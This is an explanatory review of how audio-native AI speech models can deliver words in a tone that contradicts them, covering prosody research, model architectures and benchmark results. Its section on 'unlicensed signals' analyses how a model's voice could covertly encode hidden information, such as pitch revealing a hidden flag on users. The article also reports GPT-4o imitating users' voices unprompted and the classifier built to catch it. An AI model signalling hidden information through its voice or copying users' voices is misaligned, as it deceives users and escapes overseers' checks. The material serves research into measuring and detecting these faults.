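# When an audio-native model's delivery contradicts its words

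## Words, delivery and what counts as a contradiction

An audio-native model is an AI model that takes in speech and generates speech itself, without reducing everything to text in between. Developers also call these models end-to-end or speech-to-speech. Since the model produces both the wording and the sound of a reply, the two can conflict. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant that her dog died, and the assistant answers "I'm so sorry, that must be very hard" in the quick, bright voice of someone announcing a prize. Someone who heard the reply would notice a problem that someone who only read it would miss.

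The transcript records the words of an utterance but not how the speaker said them. Delivery is everything else in the speech, including pitch, pace, loudness, voice quality, accent, laughter and sighs. Prosody is the part of delivery made up of pitch, timing, loudness and stress, though definitions vary on borderline cases. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also count subtler changes in the sound that affect voice quality, and they leave open whether laughter belongs. In the condolence example, the words are appropriate but the prosody isn't.

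A cascaded system could produce the same bad reply in a different way. In the simplest design, three programs pass only text to one another: speech recognition transcribes the user's words, a text model writes an answer, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. If the software reads a condolence brightly, the fault is in the reading, because the software received only the words. Other cascaded systems pass on more than text. In *PRISM* (2026), a design for empathetic spoken dialogue, the speech stage also receives a target emotion and measurements of the user's voice, which it uses to set the prosody. An audio-native model doesn't separate wording from delivery as cleanly. Its backbone, the language model that works out what to say, feeds a speech head, which turns the backbone's output into audio (some developers call the two parts the Thinker and the Talker), and the tone of the reply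 is partly the model's own product. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice AI, scores the voice separately from the understanding because a system can understand a user correctly and still answer in the wrong tone.

### What the transcript leaves open

The transcript alone is not enough to judge whether a delivery is wrong. In "She sent the report on Monday", the speaker should stress "she" if someone asked who sent it, and "Monday" if someone asked when. *Knowing What to Stress* (2026) presents a test of text-to-speech systems that uses cases like this, where the conversation determines which word to stress. None of the systems tested reliably stressed the right word.

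Emotion is tied even less closely to the words. Nakaguro and Yoshino (2026), in *Exploring Emotional Nuances in Spoken Dialogue*, had six trained performers record 149 Japanese sentences, each in five emotional states, and paired every version with a suitable reply. The same transcript, "What should I do?", is paired with "Please help me" when the speaker sounds happy, "Please think about that for yourself" when the speaker sounds angry, and "Please take a break" when the speaker sounds sad.

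Yadavalli and colleagues tried to measure how much a listener loses without the sound, using human speech from television and podcasts. Their quantity is mutual information:

MI(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about some feature of the utterance, such as whether it is sarcastic, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains given the channel X, either the audio or the text. They estimated the remaining uncertainty by training classifiers on each channel and measuring their prediction error (the cross-entropy loss). For sarcasm and for emotion, the audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text. For whether the sentence was a question, which word order often shows in English, it carried 2.4 times as much. One of their examples of a line that is ambiguous in writing is "I really love this place!"

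The tenfold figure compares a modest amount with a tiny one, since even the audio removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm or emotion. The classifiers also worked on one sentence at a time, and the authors expect that earlier text would add a lot of information. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, an old, small language model. A reader with the whole conversation and a better grasp of language would recover more from the words than these classifiers did.

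The standard for delivery therefore has to come from the transcript, the conversation and any style instructions together. The licensed delivery is the range of deliveries that fit all of these. Several usually fit, as a condolence can be soft and slow or plain and steady. Instructions change the range, so a user who asks for a pirate voice has licensed one. The user's own voice is also part of the conversation, but copying how it sounds is not a safe rule. For example, *EchoChat* (2026), a work on empathetic spoken dialogue, uses a scoring rubric that penalizes a mock-cheery tone toward a user who is joking at their own expense while feeling bad.

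### Speaking against one's own words

People often deliberately use a tone that doesn't match their words. Rose (2025), in the textbook chapter *Nonverbal Communication*, describes a game that two-year-olds understand, in which an adult with open arms and an inviting voice forbids a child to come and hug them, and the child laughs and runs up. A doctor may give a frightening test result in a level voice so that the patient can take it in. A guest who says "well, that went brilliantly" in a flat tone after a ruined dinner is being ironic. None of these is a mistake, but a rule that tone must match the literal words would flag all of them.

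*When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) sorts behaviour that conflicts with a speaker's words by its function. Strengthening covers sarcastic irony (praise delivered scornfully) and kind irony (scorn delivered warmly), where the clash shows the listener what the speaker really means. Mitigating softens the words. A mother who says "We need to work on these grades" warmly still means the criticism, but her warmth protects the relationship. A speaker can also mitigate a compliment by giving it with little enthusiasm. The remaining category, leaking, is unintentional, as when a woman tells her best friend, who is about to move across the country, "I'm really happy for you", and her distress shows anyway. Leaking presupposes that the speaker has a feeling to hide, and a model may not have one.

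The two authors use "mismatch" for any nonverbal behaviour that carries information the words lack, which includes well-placed sarcasm. The sense that matters for judging a model's speech is narrower. It covers only delivery outside the licensed range, and well-placed sarcasm is within that range.

They also tested how much context a language model needs before it chooses a delivery that contradicts the words. They wrote or generated 18 short scenarios, each ending in one speaker's line, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose facial movements, gaze, head movements and prosody for that line. The model chose a mismatch in 4 scenarios when given only the line, in 12 when also given the preceding dialogue, and in 16 when the prompt added a description of the relationship and the setting. When the prompt named the kind of mismatch, the model chose one in all 18. The two scenarios that needed this explicit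 instruction both involved criticism softened by warmth. In another scenario, a theatre director tells the lead actor, just after a standing ovation, "It was a complete disaster from start to finish." With the full context, the model chose a suppressed smile and a flat, deadpan voice.

This is decent evidence that context is the main thing that licenses a mismatch between words and delivery. But every scenario was designed to suit a mismatch, so the experiment does not show whether extra context would also push a model into irony where irony is out of place. No one heard the prosody either, because the model described it in writing and the animation software could not voice it. In one test with the finished videos, 46 of 49 viewers picked the warm version of the mother's line as the more positive one, but they were judging her face and head.

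### Three kinds of mismatch

The clearest mismatch is a delivery that expresses the opposite emotion or stance to the words, such as a condolence spoken in a bright voice. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) created a very similar case by having text-to-speech software read "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" under the emotion tag "euphoric". The *EchoChat* rubric caps the audio score at 2 for a bright, excited tone toward a user who is breaking down. Stance can also clash without any strong emotion, as when an assistant says "good question" with a sneer or agrees to a request in a voice that sounds like a refusal.

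Delivery can also lack expression. For example, a user says she has passed her final exam, and the assistant congratulates her in the voice it would use to read a bus timetable. That voice conveys no wrong emotion and would suit the timetable, so flatness is a fault only when the moment calls for more expression. In practice, the line between flat and contrary delivery is blurry. The rubric in *EmoOmni* (2026) gives 2 points for a fitting tone, 1 for a tone that is polite and broadly right but formulaic or flat, and 0 for a tone that conflicts with the user's emotion or stays mechanical in response to strong feeling.

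The last kind of mismatch is an added sound or voice trait that has no basis in the words, the conversation or the instructions. Examples are a giggle in the middle of a safety warning, a sigh before an ordinary answer, an accent that starts halfway through a sentence, and a second speaker's voice replacing the first. Such a reply can be a mismatch even when its emotion is right.

Human listeners seem to agree more on some of these than on others. Bamgbose and colleagues had three linguists rate synthetic clips with deliberately introduced faults, and measured how well the linguists agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.71 for a voice that changes partway through, 0.60 for emotion that does not suit the content, and 0.46 for too little or too much expression. The order is tentative because the samples were small and the margins of error overlap, but it makes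 sense, since a change of speaker is nearly a matter of fact and the right amount of warmth is partly taste. The faults were also cruder than most that would occur by accident. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers increasingly use an audio judge, an audio language model that scores another model's speech, and any vagueness in the human standard carries over to the judge's scores.

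A related idea is the unlicensed signal, which is information in the delivery that the transcript, the conversation and the style instructions neither state nor call for. A stray giggle is an obvious example, but other signals could be too faint for any listener to notice. If a model's pitch ran slightly higher whenever its answer was wrong, each reply might sound normal and stay well within the licensed range, but someone who compared thousands of replies could learn something from the pitch that the words didn't convey.

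### What Mehrabian tested

The claim that communication is "93 percent nonverbal" goes back to two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with different colleagues in 1967. People who have heard the figure will expect tone to outweigh words whenever the two conflict. *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* describes both experiments clearly.

For the first, Mehrabian and Morton Wiener chose nine words: three positive ("honey", "thanks", "dear"), three neutral ("maybe", "really", "oh") and three negative ("don't", "brute", "terrible"). Two speakers recorded each word in a liking, a neutral and a disliking tone, so the word and the tone disagreed in most recordings. Listeners rated the speaker's attitude toward an imaginary addressee. A third were told to attend only to the word's meaning, a third only to the tone, and a third to everything. Tone dominated the ratings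 of listeners who attended to everything, but the word had the largest effect on the ratings of those told to attend to its meaning.

The second experiment, with Susan Ferris, used only the word "maybe", which two speakers recorded in the three tones. Participants heard the recordings while looking at photographs of positive, neutral or negative faces. The face had more effect than the voice. In the last paragraph of their paper, Mehrabian and Ferris combined the results of both experiments into one weighted sum, with 0.07 for words, 0.38 for voice and 0.55 for face (Dori-Hacohen, 2024, *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*).

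The merged formula has weaker support than the findings of either experiment. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, points out that neither study compared words, voice and face together, and that a test built on the single word "maybe" makes language nearly irrelevant by design. Both experiments also used only single words and concerned only whether the speaker likes someone. They made the channels conflict, which mostly doesn't happen in ordinary talk. Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, restricts the equation to people talking about their feelings or attitudes. In a letter to Lapakko, he called applying it more widely absurd, because if he tells you which drawer of his desk holds the eraser, the words plainly carry more than 7 percent of the message. Still, of the 79 websites Lapakko checked that repeated the numbers, 75 did so without question, and only one correctly limited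 them to emotional meaning.

Dropping the face because a voice assistant has none, and keeping 7 to 38 as the balance between words and voice, doesn't help, because those weights come from the same merger. A smaller finding still holds and does apply to the condolence. When people judge how a speaker feels about someone, and a short utterance conflicts with its tone, they rely more on the tone unless told otherwise. That is roughly the position of a grieving user who wants to know whether the assistant's sympathy sounds real, but not of a user who wants a departure time.

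### Terms for looking inside a model

Mehrabian's listeners rated what a speaker seemed to feel, and those ratings describe the impression a voice makes. Researchers who study a neural network can also examine the computation that produced the voice. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes internally at one layer and one position in its input or output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "cheerful" or "sad", from hidden states. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain that information in readable form, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test for use with activation steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs and see what changes. If a "cheerful" direction brightens the voice and leaves the words alone, then hidden states along that direction can affect delivery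 without passing through the transcript.

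## How audio-native models produce words and voice

The way a developer connects the parts of a model determines whether anything besides the words can affect how a reply sounds. Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba released in 2025, is a good example because anyone can download and inspect the trained network. When the user whose dog died talks to it, an audio encoder compresses the sound of her voice into one list of numbers for every 80 milliseconds. The Thinker, the model's backbone, receives those lists instead of a transcript and generates "I'm so sorry, that must be very hard" piece by piece, as a text chatbot would. While the Thinker is still generating text, the Talker, a speech head a tenth of its size, turns the reply into audio tokens, and a small network called Code2Wav turns the tokens into a sound wave. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a theoretical delay of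 234 milliseconds before the first piece of audio is ready.

### Audio tokens

A language model predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. To generate speech this way, it needs a vocabulary of sounds, which a neural codec supplies. The codec's encoder turns recorded speech into tokens for training, and its decoder turns tokens back into sound. Qwen3-Omni's codec divides speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with 16 tokens, each from its own codebook, a list of 2,048 codes. The first codebook mostly captures the content of the speech, and the later ones add detail that the earlier ones missed. The Talker predicts the first token of a frame, and a smaller network predicts the other 15. Alibaba did not release the encoder, but *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) showed that the Talker behaves as if its training tokens came from Mimi,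 a codec by the French lab Kyutai.

Audio tokens can hold far more information per second of speech than text tokens. Each audio code is one of 2,048 and holds up to 11 bits, so 16 codes per frame at 12.5 frames a second can hold up to 2,200 bits per second. *FLM-Audio* (2025) reports that a second of speech corresponds to only three or four text tokens, which is at most 70 bits with Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary of about 152,000 text tokens. These figures are upper limits, and much of the difference goes to the speaker's voice and the exact shape of each sound, but that would still leave plenty of room for a faint signal.

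### A backbone with a separate speech head

The Talker needs the text of the reply, but the Qwen Team has changed what else it receives. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it receives the text tokens and the Thinker's hidden states. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the Talker starts before the text is complete, so it has to set a tone before the sentence is finished. A reply that begins "I'm so" could continue with "sorry" or "pleased", and the hidden states contain hints about which word is coming. The Talker also needs the tokens because words that sound nothing alike can have very similar hidden states.

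Qwen3-Omni's Talker no longer receives the hidden states for the text. The team argued that the text tokens carry effectively the same information. It still receives features that the Thinker computes from the user's audio and video, partly so that translated speech can keep the original speaker's prosody. Qwen3.5-Omni keeps this route, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

The team's argument works for a word's identity, but a hidden state also reflects the word's context. In *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, Gong (2026) gives the example of the Chinese character 地, which is pronounced "de" in some sentences and "di" in others. MiniMind-O, Gong's very small open model, therefore gives its Talker hidden states from a middle layer of the Thinker. By that layer, the state has accumulated context but has not yet narrowed to the choice of the next text token.

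Hidden states may also cause some flat delivery. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* that these states develop to predict text, so a speech head that reuses them receives the meaning in a form poorly suited to shaping prosody and produces the right words in a flat voice.

Some models reason privately before they answer, and that reasoning might affect the voice. *SHANKS* (2025) adapts Qwen2.5-Omni to think silently and passes only the answer's tokens, with their hidden states, to the Talker. The network computes those hidden states with access to the earlier reasoning, so they could carry traces of it. In *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the Talker receives only the answer's tokens, so reasoning can't reach the voice through hidden states.

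*JoyAI-Talker* (2026), from the Chinese company JD.com, also has a Thinker and a Talker, but the Thinker sends the Talker only text: the reply, style instructions, and tags for events such as a sigh or a laugh. Its developers list this as a limitation, because details such as the user's exact pitch can't reach the Talker directly. But anyone investigating a strange delivery can read which tone the Thinker specified.

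### Text and speech in one model

Other developers omit the separate speech head and add audio tokens to the language model's vocabulary. The model then produces one sequence that alternates between stretches of text and speech. Each audio token can depend on everything earlier in the sequence, including the user's audio, so the speech can draw on information that isn't in the text.

The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes several variations. SpeechGPT generates the whole text first and then the speech, while Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni generate the two on separate channels, with the speech slightly delayed. Qwen3.5-Omni mixes designs by keeping a Talker that now interleaves text and speech tokens. The Qwen Team introduced the interleaving to reduce skipped words and misread numbers.

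Moshi, which Kyutai released in 2024, was the first open model of this kind able to hold a spoken conversation in real time. It processes three streams in parallel: the user's audio, its own audio and its own text, which its developers call the inner monologue. Every 80 milliseconds, a large network takes in all three streams and predicts the next text token. A smaller network then uses the large one's output to predict eight audio tokens, as *RetroThinker* (2026) explains. Because speech needs many more steps than text, most of the text stream is padding, according to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025). FLM-Audio later used whole sentences of text, which run slightly ahead of the speech or follow it, instead of aligning text and speech word by word. The inner monologue guides what Moshi says, but the smaller network also receives the large one's internal output, so the speech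 doesn't depend on the text alone.

### Voice models that consult a text model

Moshi is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. So is GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 as the voice of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since added a second generation, GPT-Live-1.1, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026). GPT-Live-1 passes questions that need web search or longer reasoning to a text model and keeps talking while that model works. At launch the text model was GPT-5.5, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) explains. Developers who build on GPT-Live-1 can connect GPT-6 Astra or another company's model instead, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026).

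In this arrangement, two models within an audio-native system communicate through text. In OpenAI's sample code for developers, the voice model receives the text model's answer as a string, without the text model's hidden states. Those states can therefore affect the voice only through the string and the time it takes to arrive. The voice model, which also has the user's audio, determines the tone of the answer.

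OpenAI has not published how the voice model produces that tone. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers safety tests and describes the training data in general terms. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the parameter counts, architecture details and training data as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-Live-1 has a separate speech head, or what input it would receive.

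*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that a server reconstructs the written conversation on a ChatGPT user's screen from partial transcripts and timing signals. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant may not get its own message.

### What can shape the delivery

Six inputs can change how a reply sounds, though not every design has all of them.

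- The words suggest a delivery by themselves. Even a system that receives nothing else can slow down for a condolence or raise its pitch at a question mark.
- The backbone's hidden states can carry the tone of a sentence that is still unfinished, along with the context of each word and perhaps traces of private reasoning.
- The user's audio can reach the speech head through the backbone or directly. Wang and colleagues added a second encoder that feeds the user's raw speech to the speech head.
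- The voice and style prompt sets the speaker and the manner. In Qwen3-Omni the Thinker and the Talker can have separate prompts, so a careless developer could ask one for sober wording and the other for a cheerful voice. A prompt for Qwen3.5-Omni can also include a sample of speech to imitate.
- Random sampling makes the same reply come out differently each time, because the speech head draws audio tokens from a probability distribution. Wang and colleagues use this in training, where their model speaks one text reply several times and then ranks the versions.
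- The waveform decoder affects sound quality. Qwen3-Omni's decoder receives only audio tokens, so it can't add information about the conversation, but it can add faults. Chen cites two bug reports about software that dropped 555 audio samples wherever two chunks of speech met, which one of them says caused audible clicks.

The network connection can also change the pace of speech after the model has generated it. Uberti and Malkani note that when data arrives late, the software that carries GPT-Live's audio can stretch the sound slightly to avoid a gap and then speed it up. A reply may therefore sound hesitant only because the connection was bad.

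Chen found that the user's audio can unintentionally change the model's voice. After fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni on one Chinese and one English speaker, Chen asked the model 20 questions in each language. The English voice was stable when the questions were typed but drifted toward the Chinese speaker when they were spoken. On a scale where 1 means the same voice, its similarity to the voice used for typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

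### When the voice can add nothing to the words

Let C be the context of a reply, which includes the user's audio, the earlier conversation, any hidden instructions and any private reasoning. Let T be the transcript of the reply and S the speech. In a strict cascaded system, the context affects the speech only through the transcript:

C → T → S

Once the text is fixed, then, the context makes no difference to how likely any particular recording is:

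p(s | t, c) = p(s | t)

It follows that p(c, s | t) = p(c | t) p(s | t). The conditional mutual information I(C; S | T) measures how much the speech tells about the context to someone who already has the transcript. Here it is zero, because the fraction inside the logarithm always equals 1:

I(C; S | T) = Σ p(c, s, t) log [ p(c, s | t) / (p(c | t) p(s | t)) ] = 0

Someone who has the transcript, T, could learn nothing more about the context from the recording. This holds with a fixed voice and with random sampling, as long as the random numbers are independent of the context. But T has to include everything passed to the speech software, which in JoyAI-Talker includes the style instructions and tags. Someone who saw only the spoken words could still learn from a sigh in the recording that the Thinker had classed the user as sad.

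This guarantee means that a listener can't infer anything about the context from the delivery, but it doesn't ensure that the delivery suits the words. A cascaded system can still read a condolence brightly. A system that satisfies the guarantee also has the same range of deliveries for the same words in every conversation, so it can't say "of course" more gently to a user who is crying than to one who is laughing.

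An audio-native model can do that if its speech head reads hidden states or the user's audio. Either one adds a direct arrow from C to S, and I(C; S | T) can then be greater than zero. Much of the extra information may be harmless and even welcome, like the gentler tone. To isolate the unlicensed part, let U be something that neither the conversation nor the style instructions reveal, such as private reasoning, and let L stand for the conversation and the instructions together. The speech carries an unlicensed signal about U if

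I(U; S | T, L) > 0

A faint signal of this kind can become reliable over many replies. Suppose a hidden instruction marks half of all users as suspicious, and the model says the same sentence to everyone but raises its pitch slightly in 60 percent of its replies to marked users and 40 percent of its replies to the rest. One reply gives only about 0.03 bits of information about whether a user is marked. But someone who collected 100 independent replies to one user, and guessed "marked" if more than half had the raised pitch, would be right about 98 percent of the time.

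The direct arrow makes an unlicensed signal possible, but it doesn't follow that any model has one. Because a speech head learns to imitate recorded speech, training does little to make it use parts of a hidden state that don't help predict the sound. Only measurements of generated speech can establish whether a model has such a signal. In Chen's example of the drifting voice, context did affect the speech beyond the words, but the voice revealed only whether the user had typed or spoken, and Chen had altered the model with one speaker per language.

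### Checking the words

An audio-native model can also contradict itself in a plainer way, by speaking different words from those its backbone wrote. Gong tested MiniMind-O for this. The model answered a question, speech recognition software transcribed the Talker's audio, and Gong compared that transcript with the Thinker's text. The score is the character error rate:

CER = (characters substituted + deleted + inserted) / characters in the Thinker's text

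The average character error rate was 0.0897 for the standard version of the model and 0.0900 for a larger variant, or about nine errors per hundred characters. When Gong halved the width of the standard version's Talker, the rate rose to 0.2767, so a Talker that is too small garbles the words even when the Thinker's text is fine.

The score can also count correct speech as wrong. On 20 English questions, MiniMind-O averaged 0.096, compared with 0.010 for the larger Mini-Omni. Almost three quarters of MiniMind-O's total came from one answer about the speed of light, which contained the number 299,792,458. Gong suspects the recognition software wrote the number out in words.

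The score doesn't measure tone. If the model read the condolence once softly and once like a prize announcement, and the software recognized every word both times, both readings would get a perfect score of 0. Gong acknowledges that the test leaves out naturalness.

Chen's fine-tuning experiments show that error rates can fail to reveal even a loud fault in generated speech. Chen adapted Qwen3-Omni's Talker to two new voices, using about 23 minutes of speech for each. A widely used software library incorrectly encoded the last fraction of a second of many training recordings, often turning it into a short burst of noise, and the Talker learned to reproduce the noise. Bursts ended 49 percent of the generated sentences in Chinese and 55 percent in English, but almost none when the training recordings were encoded correctly. Yet the error rates were nearly the same. In Chinese, 3.08 percent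 of characters were wrong with the faulty encoding and 3.11 percent with the correct one. In English, 1.36 and 1.16 percent of words were wrong, respectively. Chen detected the bursts by measuring the loudness of the last 80 milliseconds of each sentence.

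## What generated voices carry beyond their words

Chen's noise bursts occurred in a fine-tuning experiment. Most evidence about models as companies release them comes from safety testers, who talk to a model and note what goes wrong, and from benchmarks that score hundreds or thousands of spoken replies. The testers have reported the stranger faults, but usually without saying how often they occurred.

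### Voices and accents nobody asked for

The best-documented incident involves OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, on rare occasions during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. A transcript of such a conversation could look normal. OpenAI did not give a rate or a cause.

One network handles all of GPT-4o's input and output. OpenAI trained it to take the assistant's voice from a speech sample in the system message, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. Because the user's speech is in the same context, the model had two voices it could continue, and it may sometimes have continued the user's instead of the assistant's.

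OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices and added a classifier that monitors the audio as the model generates it and stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier cut off some non-English conversations needlessly. The test clips included other preset voices, recordings of people, and cases in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The perfect detection score shows that the classifier works, but not how often the model deviates from the chosen voice. The classifier also checks only who seems to be speaking, so it would allow a condolence delivered in a cheerful tone if the voice was the approved one.

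Outside testers heard GPT-4o speak languages other than English with a non-native accent. More than 100 testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model between March and June 2024. OpenAI did not report which languages or how many replies were affected.

Two years later, the problem seems to have receded. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-Live, OpenAI reported that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default". Testers began before the model had any safety training, and this was one of the areas where it already met OpenAI's rules. OpenAI again gave no figures. It also didn't specify whether testers only asked the model to copy voices or also watched for unrequested copying, which was the fault in GPT-4o.

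*SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to estimate the accents of spoken replies from seven models. It stopped recordings of two-person conversations after a question and had each model answer aloud, so each model's reply could be compared with the other person's. The test used 5,419 such exchanges, all in English. Most models had a mainly North American accent profile, but the profiles of Qwen2.5-Omni and Mini-Omni leaned toward Asian, Slavic and Semitic accents.

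The classifier is right about 83 percent of the time, so the averages are rough. A steady accent may also just be part of the voice the developer chose. An accent that appears partway through a reply would be more troubling, but an average over many replies can't show that.

Text-to-speech software also has trouble keeping to one voice. For *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, the voice company Hume AI asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much pairs of synthetic clips sounded like the same speaker. The best of 31 text-to-speech configurations averaged only 3.53. Voices drifted most when the software had to whisper, project loudly, shift its pitch or express strong emotion. Some systems kept the voice steady but produced only weak versions of the laughs, gasps and screams they were told to make. These systems had no conversation to react to, so if an audio-native model's voice drifts in an emotional passage,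 it may have the same weakness, and the change need not reveal anything about the user.

### Flat delivery

SPEARBench also provides the best numbers on missing expression. Thebaud and colleagues normalized each speaker's pitch, so that deep and high voices were comparable, and calculated how widely it varied. The human figure was 0.321. All seven models were below that, and the median model was at about half the human figure.

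The researchers also used software to estimate the emotion in each question and answer. Arousal is how excited or calm a voice sounds, and valence is how positive or negative it sounds. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the answer's emotion perfectly tracked the questioner's, and 0 means no relationship. The last column comes from a separate test of attitude.

| Speaker | Pitch variation | Arousal correlation | Valence correlation | Same stance as question |
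|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.321 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.299 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.219 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.176 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 97.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 0.164 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 0.161 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 97.1% |
| Mini-Omni | 0.128 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 95.7% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 0.118 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 98.0% |

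Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came close to the human range of pitch, so audio-native models don't have to sound flat. It also had the highest arousal correlation of any model, though still less than half the human one. Most other models roughly followed whether the user sounded positive or negative but hardly adjusted the intensity of their own voices. If a user shouted good news, these models would tend to sound pleased, but hardly more excited than if the user had mentioned it in passing.

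Thebaud and colleagues did not judge, reply by reply, whether the moment called for more expression. Their human speakers were also a demanding standard, because some of the recordings came from improvised scenes designed to bring out particular roles and emotions. A voice assistant doesn't need to sound like someone acting in a scene. The preset voices available for each model may also limit its range, as the researchers note. Still, the gap was large across many exchanges, so many of the models' replies were probably too flat.

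The last column shows how often the answer had the same stance as the question in the improvised scenes. An audio judge rated ten aspects of each speaker's stance, including warmth, politeness, empathy and focus. All seven models matched in more than 95 percent of cases. If those ratings are right, a voice can lose much of its pitch range and still come across as polite or warm.

But the stance result is weak evidence that the tone of the replies was right. The people in the recordings matched the question in 97.1 percent of cases, in the middle of the models' range, so the measure barely distinguishes the models from people or from each other. It also pools all ten aspects, so a reply that turned cold but stayed polite, focused and honest would still count mostly as a match. And the judge, itself an OpenAI audio model, heard the words along with the voice. GPT-Audio-1.5 had the narrowest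 range of pitch and the highest stance score, as one would expect if the judge relied mainly on the wording.

A flat voice is easier to identify as a mismatch when the user has asked for a particular delivery. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave five models spoken requests to read a sentence in a certain way. In the simpler task, the model had to keep one style, such as "sad" or "whisper", throughout the sentence. In the harder task, it had to change style partway through, for example from happy to sad. An audio judge compared each reading with one from a reference model and awarded one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

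The models had the most trouble with deliveries that changed within a sentence. The judge also gave each reading an absolute rating, which averaged 57 out of 100 for these deliveries and 66 for a constant style. In English, where the reference was Google's Gemini Audio, a version of Qwen3-Omni built for live conversation earned only 5 of every 100 available points on the harder task, while OpenAI's GPT Audio earned 53. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models often made no suitable change in the sound when given the instruction. The points also depended on whether the model read the right words fluently, so some of the losses may have had nothing to do with expression.

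*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models reply to emotional remarks, with human annotators grading how supportive the voice sounded as good, fair or poor. OpenAI's model and two generations of Qwen-Omni did better than LLaMA-Omni and Baichuan's model, but the paper still concluded that the models were "often delivering flat speech".

### Wrong and opposite emotions

It is much harder to find out how often a model says the right words with the wrong emotion. The large benchmarks collect suitable recordings, but their scores don't separate this fault from others.

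One SPEARBench score measures how well the emotion of an answer suits the question, the situation and the speakers' relationship. Human answers averaged 11.10, the two best models 10.91, and Mini-Omni 9.21. These numbers are meaningful only for comparing speakers. All the models scored reliably below the humans. Qwen2.5-Omni and especially Mini-Omni had a larger group of very low scores, which may include both replies with a clashing emotion and flat replies, because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

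*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* reports 48,053 human ratings of 15 voice systems, some audio-native and some cascaded. The systems had to deal with hostile callers, urgent callers and bad phone lines. Raters judged separately how well a system handled the caller and how natural its voice sounded, and the two ratings often diverged. GPT-Realtime-2 was among the top five systems on all four measures of behaviour but not on naturalness. A cascaded system using Deepgram's text-to-speech software was rated the most natural, at 4.27 out of 5, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 4.19.

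A natural voice can still express the wrong emotion. The urgent-caller test came closer to measuring this because raters judged whether the system was reassuring, but they judged the words and the voice together. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* therefore shows that a capable model can have a less convincing voice, but not how often a voice expresses a wrong or opposite emotion.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to reply to a user whose voice conveyed something the words did not, such as sarcasm or laughter. Gemini Audio failed on 67 of 190 Chinese examples. The researchers sorted these failures by hand and judged that in 29 of them (43.3 percent), the model had neglected how the user spoke. This percentage describes one model in one language, though the researchers present it as a general finding about audio models.

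A model that misunderstands the user can get both its words and its tone wrong, which is a different fault from saying a sympathetic sentence in a cheerful voice. In one example, a user says sarcastically, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" and Gemini Audio replies enthusiastically that it is glad the user thinks so. The tone suits the model's words, but both are wrong for the conversation, and anyone who knew the user was being sarcastic could spot the mistake in the transcript. In another example, a user laughs so hard at the class monitor's speech that their stomach hurts, and the model responds in a stiff voice with an equally stiff remark about how good speeches leave a deep impression.

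The clearest comparison of systems on conveying the wrong emotion comes from text-to-speech. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (Michel, Epure and Cerisara, 2025) compares several systems with amateur audiobook readers on lines of dialogue from novels. A line can mislead a reader who doesn't know the story. For example, "It's so good!" looks like an exclamation, but the narration after it shows that the character whispered it softly.

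One of the systems, IndexTTS2, first predicts an emotion from the text and then generates speech with that emotion. Michel and colleagues ran it once with the emotion predicted from the line alone and once with the surrounding passage included. An audio judge rated 201 lines from 1 to 5 for how well the delivery suited the story. IndexTTS2 averaged 3.33 without the passage and 3.45 with it, compared with 3.55 for the human readers and about 2.95 for the other systems.

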